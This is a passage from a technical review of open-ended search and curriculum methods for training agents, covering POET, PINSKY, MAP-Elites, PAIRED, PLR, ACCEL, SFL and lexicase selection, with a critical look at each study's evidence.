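For POET, the researchers measured variety only within one niche, the population on the first, flat course. They did not report how much the bodies differed between niches, although POET relies mainly on separate niches to keep agents different.

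The curves of variety over time average five runs, not ten. With five runs per schedule, the rank test the researchers used could not have given a corrected two-sided *p*-value below 0.01, even if every POET run had beaten every run of the other schedules. Their comparison of the final populations must therefore use more values, either all ten runs or the individual robots. If it uses individual robots, it overstates the evidence, because robots from one population are not independent.

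The POET population had also been through fewer generations than the population on the single flat course, and selection usually reduces variety over time. The 880-generation example partly eases this concern, because the researchers compare POET's bodies with the best bodies from the unchanging course over the same number of generations. By the end, the bodies on the unchanging course had settled on long, thin legs while POET's were still changing, but the example includes only one run of each.

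The researchers attribute the round robin's low variety to its speed. A robot that fails on any of the five courses will probably disappear when that course comes round, so the population quickly converges on robots that manage all of them. In the three-agent example, agent C would survive this way while A and B disappear. However, maps of leg length and width from individual runs show that the round robin explored slightly more new bodies late in the run than the unchanging course did.

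Stensby and colleagues' explanation for POET's high variety is less certain. They suggest that varied populations are more likely to transfer successfully, because they are more likely to contain a body that suits another course. Each successful transfer then copies the entire population, with all its kinds of body. Varied courses cannot fully explain the variety, because the measured population was on flat ground.

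They did not test this explanation, and others are possible. For example, a population arriving from a course with stumps may be varied simply because selection on flat ground has not yet had time to narrow it. Running POET without transfer would show whether transfer matters. Comparing the variety of populations that transferred with that of populations that did not would test the researchers' explanation more directly.

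### Varied bodies and difficult terrain

Stensby and colleagues then tested the evolved robots on 50 new courses in five levels of difficulty. On flat ground, robots from POET and from the unchanging course beat those from the round robin. On the hardest courses, which combined high stumps, wide pits and very rough ground, robots from the round robin did best. Both differences were statistically significant (*p* < 0.0001).

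The second test used courses close to the robots' training courses. POET's robots did best on their original courses and on versions with one mutation, but the round robin's robots did best after eight mutations. The researchers think these robots had given up speed for a careful gait that worked on many kinds of ground. Their scores were low everywhere, partly because a course became harder whenever a robot reached a score of 150, so the population had little chance to improve on it.

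The most varied population was therefore not the best prepared for difficult new terrain. POET did find good controllers for a wider range of leg sizes in the runs the researchers mapped. That might help a longer search, but they did not show this.

Whether a changing task separates agents also depends on how much the versions of the task conflict. De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) evolved soft robots for 100 generations, with 20 runs per condition, in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*. Each robot learned to control its body during its lifetime. In some runs its offspring inherited what it had learned, and in others they inherited only its starting settings. Passing on learned control helped even when the rough terrain changed every generation. But it hurt when the robots had to walk left in one generation and right in the next, because the offspring inherited skills for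 the wrong direction.

Passing on learned control became useful again when robots had a sensor showing the required direction, because they could learn one controller that worked in both directions. The researchers measured performance but not variety, and left changes that require different bodies to future work. Their results still suggest why rotating a population through obstacle courses might produce generalists. If one careful gait works on every course, the rotation doesn't push the population to split into specialists.

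Bodies can also stay varied without any change of task. *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining* (2025) evolved robot bodies that all used one pretrained controller. The bodies became more alike as their performance improved. Retraining the controller for the current bodies in every generation increased variety, although nothing rewarded variety. The researchers' explanation is that, without retraining, replacing the worst designs with slightly changed copies of the best eventually becomes easier than finding a better new body. This fits the first-mover advantage that Mertan and Cheney described.

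### Games with generated levels

In 2020, Dharna and colleagues adapted POET to video games, where new levels can require planning or fighting as well as movement. Their system, PINSKY (POET-Inspired Neuroevolutionary System for KreativitY), pairs game levels with neural networks that play them. Most of the experiments used dZelda, a simple Zelda-like game in which the player must take a key to a door while monsters chase it. The "d" stands for deterministic, because the monsters' moves depend only on where they start and what the player does. In some runs, a level could have several doors that the player had to reach.

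A level is a grid of tiles, and the networks see the whole map. To make a new level, PINSKY copies an existing one and adds, removes or moves an object, with a 50% chance of making another change after each one. It is more likely to add objects than to remove them. PINSKY keeps up to 30 pairs, creates levels every 25 iterations, attempts transfers every ten, and removes the oldest pairs first.

A random change to a level can make it impossible to win, for example by walling in the only key. POET's score limits are also hard to apply when points are rare. PINSKY therefore checks new levels with two outside players. A level is too easy if a player making random moves can win it, and too hard if a planning program cannot. The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible sequences of moves in a copy of the game before each real move. It has 40 milliseconds per move and needs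 a fast simulator but no training.

POET's difficulty limits depend on how well its current agents perform, while PINSKY's check stays the same regardless of the networks' skill. A level can pass because the planner can solve it, even if no network in the population is close to learning it. Mutation also tends to add objects, and the oldest, simplest levels disappear first, so levels that the networks can learn become rarer over time. In the first run with several doors, 1,353 levels passed the check and the networks solved 173.

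The game's scoring caused trouble too. It gave a point for the key, a point for opening a door and a point for each monster killed. One network took the key, killed a monster and then kept swinging its sword for the rest of the game. The researchers therefore tried a different reward for games of up to 500 moves:

- Reaching the goal after *n* moves scores 1 − *n*/500.
- Dying after *n* moves scores *n*/500 − 1.
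- Doing neither scores 0.

A player that wins in 100 moves thus gets 0.8, and one that dies after 100 moves gets −0.8. With one door, this raised the share of admitted levels that the networks solved from 64% in one run to 90% and 83% in two others. With several doors, the share rose from 12.7% to 29%, based on one run of each.

Counted per level, as in POET, a transfer round in PINSKY's first one-door run replaced the agent about half the time, close to the rate in the 2019 POET experiments. The published counts give a success rate of only 1.7% (3,705 of 216,900 attempts) because they treat every combination of 30 agents and 30 levels as an attempt, which makes 900 per round. The per-level rate was 57% for the first run with several doors and 7% for Solar Fox, another game the researchers tried, in which the player collects coins while enemies shoot at it.

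Dharna and colleagues also trained new networks on levels that PINSKY had solved, either directly on a late level or on an easy, a medium and a hard level in turn. Direct training solved the hard Solar Fox levels but not the late dZelda ones. The three-level sequence did not reach the hard level in any of the five dZelda runs they tested. They interpret this as confirming that transfer is critical. But the new networks also lacked PINSKY's other levels and agents, so the test does not isolate the effect of transfer. It also used only target levels that PINSKY had already solved, as in POET's own comparisons.

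### Transfers between different kinds of level

In 2022, Dharna and colleagues studied where the agents in PINSKY moved. They described each dZelda level by six numbers: the number of doors, monsters, pieces of wall and keys, the distance from the player to the nearest key, and the distance from that key to all the doors. They then grouped the levels, not the agents, into what they call species. They did this grouping after the runs, so it had no effect on the search.

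To compare two levels, they calculated the cosine similarity of their lists of numbers, a measure of whether the numbers are in similar proportions:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₆b₆) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The method goes through the levels and starts a new species whenever a level's similarity to every species found so far is below 0.85. It then assigns each level to the most similar species.

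A level with 2 doors, 3 monsters, 3 pieces of wall, 6 keys, 2 steps to the nearest key and 16 steps from there to the doors is written as (2, 3, 3, 6, 2, 16). Its similarity to an invented level (1, 8, 6, 2, 6, 4), which has more monsters and a shorter walk to the door, is 0.59, so the two belong to different species. But a level with all six numbers doubled has a similarity of 1 to the original and belongs to the same species, even if it is much harder. The researchers also point out that moving a monster next to the player can make a level far more difficult but may not change the numbers.

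Most transfers took place within a species. In the first run with several doors, 66% did, and 56% of all transfers were within a single species. Transfers between species were rarer, but many of the solved levels had received one:

| dZelda setting | Runs | Levels solved | Solved levels with a transfer from another species |
|---|---|---|---|
| One door, original reward | 1 | 62% | 74% |
| Several doors, original reward | 2 | 13% and 8% | 75% and 49% |
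| One door, new reward | 2 | 90% and 83% | 39% and 41% |
| Several doors, new reward | 1 | 29% | 47% |
| One door, new reward, no planner check | 1 | 61% | 41% |
| Several doors, new reward, no planner check | 1 | 10% | 31% |

In the runs with the check, the share in the last column ranged from 39% to 75%. Dharna and colleagues also describe these figures as the chance that a level was solved if it received a transfer from another species, which is hard to reconcile with their other numbers. In the first run with several doors, only 13% of levels were solved. If the chance there was 75%, at most 17% of the levels could have received such a transfer. But about a third of that run's 8,560 transfers were between species, an average of more than two per level.

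The researchers conclude that transfer between species was crucial and that the solved levels "required" it, but the table shows only that it took place. They don't report how many unsolved levels also received agents from other species, so the figures cannot show that such transfers helped. The two runs with several doors and the original reward had identical settings but gave 75% and 49%, so chance alone can make a large difference. The percentages also depend on the 0.85 threshold. A threshold of 0.6 or lower left about two species, and one of 0.9 or higher doubled the number of species.

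One such transfer in PINSKY involved two very similar levels. The child level differed from its parent only because a monster stood directly on the shortest route. The child's agent never solved its own level, but learning to deal with the monster made it good enough to take over the parent level. PINSKY solved the parent level only after this transfer. As with the kneeling walker in POET, practice on a harder task improved performance on an easier one.

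### What happened without the solvability check

Dharna and colleagues predicted that without the planner check, unsolvable levels would overwhelm the system and make the levels less varied. They tested this by removing the check in two runs, one with a single door and one with several. Most of the levels then fell into one species, and in the run with several doors, 83% of transfers took place inside a single species. One species had often dominated even with the check, especially in the runs with several doors, but less strongly.

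The networks also solved a smaller share of the levels, but some of the levels may have been impossible, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the networks learned less.

The researchers say the loss of variety hindered transfer between species, but the evidence for this is mixed. With several doors, 31% of solved levels had received such a transfer without the check, compared with 47% with it. With one door, the share was 41% without the check, about the same as in the two runs with it. Each setting had only one run without the check, so the difference could be chance.

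This experiment measured how varied the tasks were, and it gives only indirect evidence about the agents. Dharna and colleagues argue that if one agent could beat the others on all levels, its copies would have taken all 30 places in one round. Transfers would then have stopped, because an incumbent keeps its place in a tie. They saw no such pattern and conclude that the agents specialised.

That rules out a single agent that was best on every level, but closely related agents could still have held most of the levels. As in Enhanced POET, the agents may also have specialised by memorising, here by learning one route through their own level. The researchers suspect that the network's design kept it from learning more general strategies.

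### Growing networks and a grid of terrains

The extension by Nasir and colleagues, which let the walkers' networks grow, protects variety inside each niche as well as between niches. The networks start with their inputs connected directly to their outputs, and NEAT divides each course's population into species, whose members share their fitness so that one structure cannot easily take over. It measures the distance between two networks as:

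δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

*N* is the number of genes in the larger network, and *W* is the average difference between the weights of the genes that both networks share. *E* and *D* count the genes that only one network has, with *E* for those added after the other network's newest gene and *D* for the rest. The constants *c* set how much each term matters. If *N* is 20, *E* is 2, *D* is 4, *W* is 0.5 and all three constants are 1, the distance is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.8.

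In the version that worked best, the algorithm transfers a species from one course to another only if the distance between the two courses' best networks is below a threshold. It doesn't check whether the transferred networks score higher. This is more like migration between islands than POET's transfer, which moves an agent because it does better on the new course.

Nasir and colleagues report that the walkers in this version tried a wider range of actions than those in the version that replaced a whole population at once. This is evidence of varied behaviour, but different motor commands can produce the same gait.

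The version also needed far more evaluations than Enhanced POET. A species that had moved to another course could easily move back, which made the populations larger. The experiments did not give each method the same number of evaluations, so the extra search may explain part of the better result. The best version solved 90% of unfamiliar courses. If that figure counts the best agent on each course, a team of specialists could have reached it without any single agent being a generalist.

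In *Open-ended search for environments and adapted agents using MAP-Elites*, Norstein, Ellefsen and Glette (2023) replaced POET's list of courses with a fixed grid. Each of its 25 × 25 cells holds one terrain and one creature built from rectangles and circles. Small networks like those in Enhanced POET generate the terrain, and a sine wave moves each part of the creature's body. The score is the distance the creature covers.

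The search starts with 500 random pairs and then follows the usual MAP-Elites steps, with 500 pairs per round. It mutates every creature and gives each terrain a 20% chance of mutating. A pair's terrain determines its cell, and the pair can enter an empty cell only if its creature covers more than 100 units.

They compared two grids. One sorted terrains by maximum height and average steepness. The other sorted them by the number of nodes in the network that drew the terrain and by how unfamiliar the terrain was. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, on the terrains found so far. The less a terrain resembles those, the harder it is to reconstruct. They retrained the autoencoder every 100 iterations, so the meaning of the cells changed during the run and the search might, in theory, continue to find new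 terrain after a fixed grid had filled up.

Norstein and colleagues ran each version 29 times, averaging about 682,000 evaluations per run. The version with a grid based on height and steepness explored many more kinds of terrain and solved more of the difficult ones. The other version solved about as many terrains in total, but more of them were easy. The researchers measured coverage on a finer grid that also used height and steepness, which favoured the first version. The runs were also too short to show whether the changing cells would have kept the search going longer.

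They did not compare their method with POET and left a comparison of efficiency to future work. They measured the variety of terrains but not of creatures, although they showed solved examples with different bodies. The grid preserves different terrains, so similar creatures could fill most of it if they walked well.

Each creature also competes together with its own terrain. In POET, a newcomer must beat the current agent on that agent's course. In the grid, a pair can win a cell because its terrain is easier, as long as the terrain's height and steepness fall within the cell's range. Each cell therefore favours the easiest terrain in its range, which puts less pressure on the creatures to develop new ways of moving.

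## Training one generalist on chosen tasks, 2020 to 2026

Another group of researchers also kept many courses, as POET does, but trained a single agent on all of them, so only the tasks were diverse. They wanted agents that could cope with unfamiliar situations, as a robot must when it trains in simulation and then works in a real warehouse. The simplest version, domain randomisation, picks tasks at random, and later versions try to choose tasks that teach the agent more.

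Dennis, Jaques and colleagues named the problem unsupervised environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). Researchers in this field call each maze, course or track a level. Most train the agent with PPO, the reinforcement learning method that Wang and colleagues compared with POET in 2020.

### Choosing levels by regret

One way to choose levels is to look for those on which the agent scores worst. Dennis and colleagues found that a program with this aim builds mazes whose goal no agent can reach. POET avoids such levels by requiring a minimum score on new courses, but its limit of 50 only makes sense for the walker's scoring system, and someone has to set it by hand. Dennis and colleagues proposed choosing levels by regret:

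regret = best achievable score on the level − the agent's score on the level

In a common version of the maze task, an agent that reaches the goal after *T* steps scores 1 − *T*/250, and one that fails scores 0. Here are four invented mazes:

| Maze | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room, goal 10 steps away | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
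| Route of 50 steps, agent gets lost | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Route of 150 steps, agent gets lost | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The agent's regret is zero on the trivial maze because it can't improve there, and zero on the impossible maze because no other agent could do better. Its regret is higher on the shorter of the other two mazes, so a program that maximises regret begins with the easiest maze the agent still fails. When the agent learns to solve that maze, its regret there drops and the program moves on to the harder one.

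Training is then a game in which one side chooses levels to raise the regret and the agent learns to lower it. If the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the agent's worst regret on any level is as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues also proved that, in tasks where success always scores well above failure, the agent with the smallest worst-case regret succeeds on every solvable level if any single agent can. Neither result guarantees that training will reach the equilibrium.

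This rule favours all-rounders even more than averaging does. In the three-agent example, the best score on each task is 10, so specialists A and B each have a worst-case regret of 8, while C, which scores 7 on both tasks, has a worst-case regret of 3. If C scored only 5 on both, its worst-case regret would be 5 and it would still win, although its average would be lower than the specialists'.

### A designer and two learners

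The best achievable score on a new level is usually unknown, so every practical method has to estimate it. Dennis and colleagues used a second learner for this in their algorithm PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), which repeats four steps:

1. A neural network, the designer, builds a maze by placing the start, the goal and then the blocks one at a time.
2. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each attempt the maze several times.
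3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The designer and the antagonist learn to raise this estimate, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

The designer gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail it. In tests on unfamiliar mazes drawn by people, with five training runs per method, PAIRED's protagonist solved a labyrinth in 40% of attempts. Agents trained on the worst-scoring mazes solved it in 10%, and agents trained on random mazes never did. On a harder maze, PAIRED's protagonist succeeded in 18% of attempts, and the other two methods had success rates of 0%.

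Dennis and colleagues also tried a rough stand-in for POET, in which a population of designers built levels to lower the scores of a population of agents. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on random mazes. The stand-in had no minimum score for new levels and no lasting pairs of level and agent, so the result is weak evidence about POET.

Random mazes did much better in later work. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* reports that, on twelve mazes designed by people, agents trained on random mazes had an average success rate of 62%, compared with 39% for agents trained with PAIRED. The PAIRED figures came from an earlier study. Results also depend on how the random levels are drawn. In a small grid world with deadly lava tiles, one random generator placed tiles independently, and another first drew the number of tiles and then placed them. Agents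 trained with the second generator solved 23% of levels with 20 lava tiles, compared with 6% for agents trained with the first.

PAIRED is also hard to train. The designer places dozens of blocks before it receives any reward, and then has to learn which of them mattered. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* reports that on generated racing tracks, the designer often exploited accidental differences between the two agents by producing simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

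### Replaying levels and editing them

Prioritised level replay (PLR) generates levels at random instead of using a designer network. It estimates the agent's regret on each level and stores the highest-scoring ones in a buffer. It then trains the agent on levels from the buffer, favouring those with high scores and those it has not used for a while. In a later version, the agent learns only from the replayed levels, and the random ones only fill the buffer. This version has the same guarantee at equilibrium as PAIRED.

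PLR has no second agent, so it estimates regret from the agent's own predictions. During training, the agent also learns to predict how much reward it will still collect from each situation. The usual estimate, positive value loss, is:

score = average over all steps of max(0, Aₜ), where Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here δₜ is the surprise at step *t*, which is the reward plus γ times the new prediction, minus the old prediction. The constants γ and λ, both slightly below 1, make later surprises count less. A level scores highly if things often went better than the agent expected. Another estimate, MaxMC, subtracts the agent's current predictions from the highest score it has ever reached on the level.

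On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels, PLR significantly reduced the gap between scores on training levels and on new levels in seven games, compared with choosing levels uniformly at random. But PLR can only pick from the levels a random generator produces, and when the space of possible levels is large, the generator rarely produces one that is both hard and useful.

ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which *Evolving Curricula* introduced in 2022, adds mutation. It starts with simple levels, such as empty rooms or nearly flat ground, and then repeats these steps:

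1. Train the agent on a level from the buffer.
2. Make a few small random changes to that level, such as adding or removing a block.
3. Let the agent try the edited level without learning from it, and estimate its regret.
4. Put the edited level in the buffer if its regret is high enough.

The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret, so a small change to a useful level will often produce another useful one. Editing works like POET's mutation of courses, but no level has its own agent.

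On the twelve test mazes, ACCEL solved 90% and PLR 71%, averaged over five runs each. The agents had trained in 15 × 15 mazes. In mazes of 51 × 51 tiles, ACCEL's agents solved 53%, PLR's solved 25%, and all the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, a rule that works in any maze whose walls are all connected. This is a general skill, unlike the single routes that PINSKY's networks may have memorised. In mazes of 101 × 101 tiles, no method solved more than 8%.

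A further experiment isolated the effect of editing by replacing the edited levels with an equal number of extra random ones. Average success on eleven mazes fell from 79% to 58%.

The buffer of levels can itself converge prematurely, with a few families of levels taking over much as a few families of agents do in ordinary evolution. In the lava grid, the researchers traced the highest-regret levels back to their ancestors. Descendants of ten starting levels made up a much larger share of these levels in a small buffer with no new random levels than in a bigger buffer that kept receiving them. The agent with the more varied buffer also did better on test levels.

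DeepMind applied similar ideas on a much larger scale in 2021 with XLand, a simulated game world in which a program generates both the surroundings and the goals. A filter screened out training tasks that seemed too easy or too hard for the agents, a procedure that *Evolving Curricula* describes as similar to PLR. Like PLR and ACCEL, XLand was meant to produce agents that could handle a wide range of tasks. It inspired XLand-Minigrid, a much smaller grid world that later studies use to compare training methods. Each XLand-Minigrid task combines a goal with rules about what happens when objects meet, and one standard collection contains three million tasks.

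### ACCEL and POET on the same walker

The ACCEL researchers also trained agents on POET's two-legged walker, using the same five genes and the same three conditions for difficulty as Wang and colleagues. They ran each method ten times for 50,000 PPO updates. The share of extremely challenging courses in ACCEL's buffer grew during training, although ACCEL has no novelty ranking like POET's. But a course enters the buffer because its estimated regret is high, so the agent can't necessarily solve it.

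They then tested the agents on courses not used in training. The comparison included ALP-GMM, an older method that draws courses from the regions where the agent's score is changing fastest.

| Test courses | PLR | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Gaps | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Stairs (absent from training) | 2% | 1% | 12% |
| Bipedal Walker Hardcore | 21% | 20% | 65% |
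| Extremely challenging, newly drawn each time | 1% | 2% | 12% |

ACCEL was the best of the three on every type of course, although its lead over ALP-GMM on gaps was within the margin of error. It still failed on about seven out of eight extremely challenging courses. POET is missing from the table because it needs so much computation that the researchers did not rerun it, and instead compared ACCEL with POET's published results.

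ACCEL needed only one GPU, whereas each POET run had used 256 processor cores for ten days. The ACCEL paper puts its simulated steps at less than 0.05% of POET's in the introduction, but at less than 0.5% in the section on the walker. The second figure is more plausible. A 30,000-update ACCEL run on a wider set of obstacles took 2.07 billion steps. For that to be 0.05% of a POET run, the POET run would need over four trillion steps, but the main runs in 2019 had roughly 440 million walks of at most 2,000 steps each, which is less than one trillion. Part of the saving probably comes from the learning algorithm, since POET's ES makes one update from 512 complete walks, while ACCEL's PPO learns from individual steps.

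The researchers then recreated the terrain settings of six of POET's hardest published courses from their genes. They ran each of the ten ACCEL agents 100 times on each setting, with a new random terrain every time. The average success rate was 12% on one setting and between 0% and 3% on the other five. Nine of the ten agents solved at least one of the six settings at least once.

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. POET fixes the random seed, so its agents had each solved one terrain per setting, while the ACCEL agents had to handle any terrain the setting could produce. POET's minimum score for new courses makes this difference larger, because a seed that happens to give gentle obstacles is more likely to pass than other seeds for the same setting.

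PLR also stores the seed of each level, so its replayed courses stay the same. But its single network has to cope with a large buffer of terrains and can't rely on memorising any one of them. A fairer test would have run POET's agents on new terrains generated from the genes of their own courses. If they succeeded where ACCEL failed, that would be good evidence that specialists can solve courses a generalist can't.

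### Levels the agent had already mastered

Two years later, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested whether the usual estimates of regret measure it. Their main test was JaxNav, in which a simulated robot uses laser range readings to find its way through a cluttered map. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those one trained agent never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC rose slightly with the agent's success rate, whereas a measure of regret should fall. Positive value loss was so noisy that it gave high scores to many levels the agent had already mastered.

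They compared the estimates with a simple measure of how much an agent can still learn from a level, which they call learnability:

learnability = p × (1 − p)

Here *p* is the agent's success rate on the level. Learnability is 0 for levels that the agent always or never solves, 0.09 at a success rate of 90%, and at most 0.25, at 50%. They then measured the levels in each method's buffer, averaged over training:

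| Levels | Average success rate | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|
| PLR with positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| Random levels, before selection by learnability | 69% | 0.01 |
| Levels selected by learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

By this measure, the curated buffers were hardly better than random levels. The agents spent most of their training on levels they could already solve.

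Rutherford and colleagues built a training method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), on this measure. By default, SFL has the agent play 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It then trains the agent on a mixture of these and new random levels for 50 rounds before choosing a new set.

They compared SFL with domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav with one robot, JaxNav with four robots, mazes, and XLand-Minigrid. They left ACCEL out of XLand-Minigrid because it can't edit that domain's fixed list of tasks. They ran each method five or ten times. To measure robustness, they tested each agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, then tested it again on the levels where it did worst. The second test matters because some levels look hard only through bad luck in the first.

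With four robots, PLR and ACCEL did no better than domain randomisation. With one robot, all the methods had similar success rates over the full set of levels, and in the mazes most of them did about equally well on the human-designed levels. SFL did clearly better on each agent's worst levels in both domains, and it also did best in the other two domains. It had little or no advantage in mazes with half as many walls, where random levels were enough.

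The maze result conflicts with ACCEL's large lead over random levels in 2022. Rutherford and colleagues tuned PPO for domain randomisation first and kept those settings for every method, so their random baseline may have been stronger than the 2022 one. They did not test the walker, so their study does not challenge ACCEL's results there.

The fault lay mainly in the estimates of regret rather than in the idea of regret itself. In the one-robot domain, the study also tested a method that scored each level by its true failure rate, 1 − *p*, and drew only from solvable levels. This method did about as well as SFL, but it did badly without the filter for solvability. Replacing MaxMC with learnability also improved the older methods.

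SFL works only where each attempt either succeeds or fails, and it needs many extra attempts to measure success rates. Running thousands of simulations in parallel made those attempts fast in these experiments, but with four robots SFL still took about 25 hours per run, compared with 18 for ACCEL. SFL also depends on a random generator that produces useful levels often enough.

### Repairs in 2025 and 2026

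Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, addressed the missing guarantee that training settles down. In their version, the level chooser is a list of probabilities *y*, one for each level in a fixed set. It tries to maximise

y₁s₁ + y₂s₂ + … + αH(y)

where *s* is the regret on each level and H(y) is the entropy, which is highest when all levels are equally likely. Without the entropy term, the chooser would put all its weight on the single worst level. With it, the best probabilities are proportional to exp(s/α). If two levels have regrets of 0.8 and 0.4 and α is 0.4, the first gets 73% of the training and the second 27%.

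They prove that if the chooser learns much faster than the agent, training finds a policy that small changes can't noticeably improve. This is weaker than solving every solvable level. Their working system also breaks the proof's assumptions by replacing levels during training and often using scores other than regret.

Monette and colleagues also extended learnability to tasks with graded scores. A level now ranks highly if the agent's scores on it vary a lot and their average is close to the agent's average on the other levels. In the mazes, the new system did better than earlier methods, and the version using true regret was the most robust. In XLand-Minigrid, only the version using learnability did better than earlier methods. In Craftax, a more complex survival game, SFL with the extended measure did as well as the new system. They note that training on random levels remains competitive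 in simple environments, and that level-selection methods tend to work best when the agent also trains on some unselected levels.

In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) studied cases where useful levels are rare. They added a key and a locked door to the maze task. In most random mazes the agent can walk around the door, so only a few levels teach it to fetch the key. PLR did extremely poorly with either of the old estimates, and SFL also did poorly.

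The new estimate measures missed opportunities by comparing, at each step, the best outcome implied by the agent's predictions over the next few steps with where the agent ended up. Suppose an agent at a fork predicts a score of 0.4. One step later it is beside the key and predicts 0.8, but then it wanders off and predicts 0.1. The missed opportunity is about 0.7. Positive value loss would mostly count the step that went better than expected. Levels the agent has never solved get a score of zero, which keeps out most impossible levels but also excludes hard ones until the agent first solves them by luck.

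The new estimate improved both PLR and ACCEL. Mead and colleagues combined it with a learned designer that builds each part of a maze just before it comes into the agent's view. The designer can receive credit for each part as the agent encounters it, which eases the problem that held PAIRED back. This system did best in the key mazes, over eight runs per method, and its lead was larger when the training mazes were 21 × 21 tiles instead of 13 × 13. But it took about four times as long to train as PLR or ACCEL, and Mead and colleagues gave each method the same number of updates, not the same computing time.

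### Adding diversity to the level buffer

Choosing levels by regret doesn't prevent a buffer from filling up with near-copies of one good level. *Generalization through Diversity* (Li, Varakantham and Li, 2023) adds a term that rewards difference between levels. Like Enhanced POET, it compares levels through behaviour rather than genes, but it uses only one agent. The method records the situations the agent meets and its actions on each level, then calculates the Wasserstein distance between two levels' records, which is how far one set would have to move on average to match the other. If the agent's positions were 1, 2 and 3 on one level and 1, 2 and 6 on another, the distance between those positions would be 1.

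A level's diversity is its distance from the most similar level in the buffer. The algorithm ranks the levels by diversity and by regret, turns each ranking into probabilities, and mixes them:

probability of replay = ρ × (probability from diversity) + (1 − ρ) × (probability from regret)

In ten runs on the mazes, the combined method scored over 20% higher than PLR. On the walker, it did best on all six kinds of test course. Ranking by diversity alone did at least as well as PLR in the mazes and better on five of the six walker courses. Li and colleagues conclude that diversity contributes more than regret. Given the later findings in *No Regrets*, the result may be due as much to their weak regret estimate, positive value loss, as to the value of diversity. The method also regularly replays the whole buffer to update the distances, which adds simulation that a comparison by number of PPO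 updates doesn't count. Li and colleagues did not compare the method with ACCEL.

A related method, from *Marginal Benefit and Diversity Induced Unsupervised Environment Design* (Li, Li and Varakantham, 2023), picks a few representative situations from each level and replaces the level in the buffer that most resembles the others. It also estimates regret by comparing the agent with an older copy of itself, instead of training a second learner as PAIRED does.

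Both methods make the training levels more varied, but neither keeps more than one agent. *Evolving Curricula* leaves open whether large spaces of levels would need a population of agents for enough diversity, perhaps with Enhanced POET's novelty measure.

### One robust agent or many specialists

The choice between the two approaches depends partly on what the agents are for. Anyone using a POET population on a new course has to pick a specialist, and the scores from Enhanced POET suggest that most would fail. A generalist removes the need to pick. Training on many courses also did not noticeably lower the ACCEL agent's score on the one course where the researchers checked. It averaged 236 points on Bipedal Walker Hardcore, compared with 239 for an identical network trained only on that course.

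A generalist's disadvantage may be greater on extreme terrain. The ACCEL researchers expect that POET's specialists can solve some courses that their generalist cannot, though perhaps by overfitting to them. If a single agent learns to stand still in front of obstacles, as the ACCEL researchers suspect happened with some of the weaker methods, no agent from another course can replace it. Any stepping stones must come from that one network's own training, and a skill that it loses is gone unless a replayed level teaches it again.

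Curated tasks can therefore give an agent broad experience, but they don't preserve alternative agents. One large network may have diverse skills, such as several gaits that it switches between when it sees a gap or a stump. The walker tests measured only how well agents did, so they can't distinguish this from one cautious gait that works almost everywhere, as in the round robin that Stensby and colleagues ran.

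## Selecting on many tasks without averaging the scores, 2012 to 2026

A population can keep specialists on a fixed set of tasks, without separate niches, if the algorithm never adds up the scores. Lee Spector proposed such a rule, lexicase selection, in 2012 for genetic programming, which evolves computer programs. Each program runs on a set of test cases, small tasks that each pair an input with the correct output. A program's error on a test case is the distance between its output and the correct one. Older methods, such as tournament selection, compare programs by their total or average error.

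Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2019), in *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*, give these steps for choosing one parent:

1. Put the whole population in a pool and shuffle the test cases into a random order.
2. Keep only the programs with the lowest error on the first case.
3. Do the same with the next case, comparing only the programs still in the pool.
4. Stop when one program is left, which becomes the parent. If the cases run out first, pick one of the remaining programs at random.

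The algorithm shuffles the cases again for every parent. Here are invented errors for four programs on four cases, which can come in 24 different orders:

| Program | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Average error | Orders that make it the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Y | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Z | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 3.75 | 6 |

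If case 1 comes first, X and Y tie with no error. If case 2 comes next, X beats Y and becomes the parent. X has the worst average of the four, but the algorithm stops before it reaches the cases that X fails. W has the best average and never becomes a parent, because it isn't the best on any case. A tournament on average error would favour W, and X could win only if every entrant were X.

In the three-agent example, lexicase would also choose A half the time, B the other half, and the all-rounder C never. But it doesn't protect specialists from a program that is best on every case, because it would choose that program as every parent. Even in ordinary runs, one program is often the parent of many programs in the next generation, and sometimes of most. Helmuth and colleagues call this hyperselection, and in earlier experiments it had no significant effect on success.

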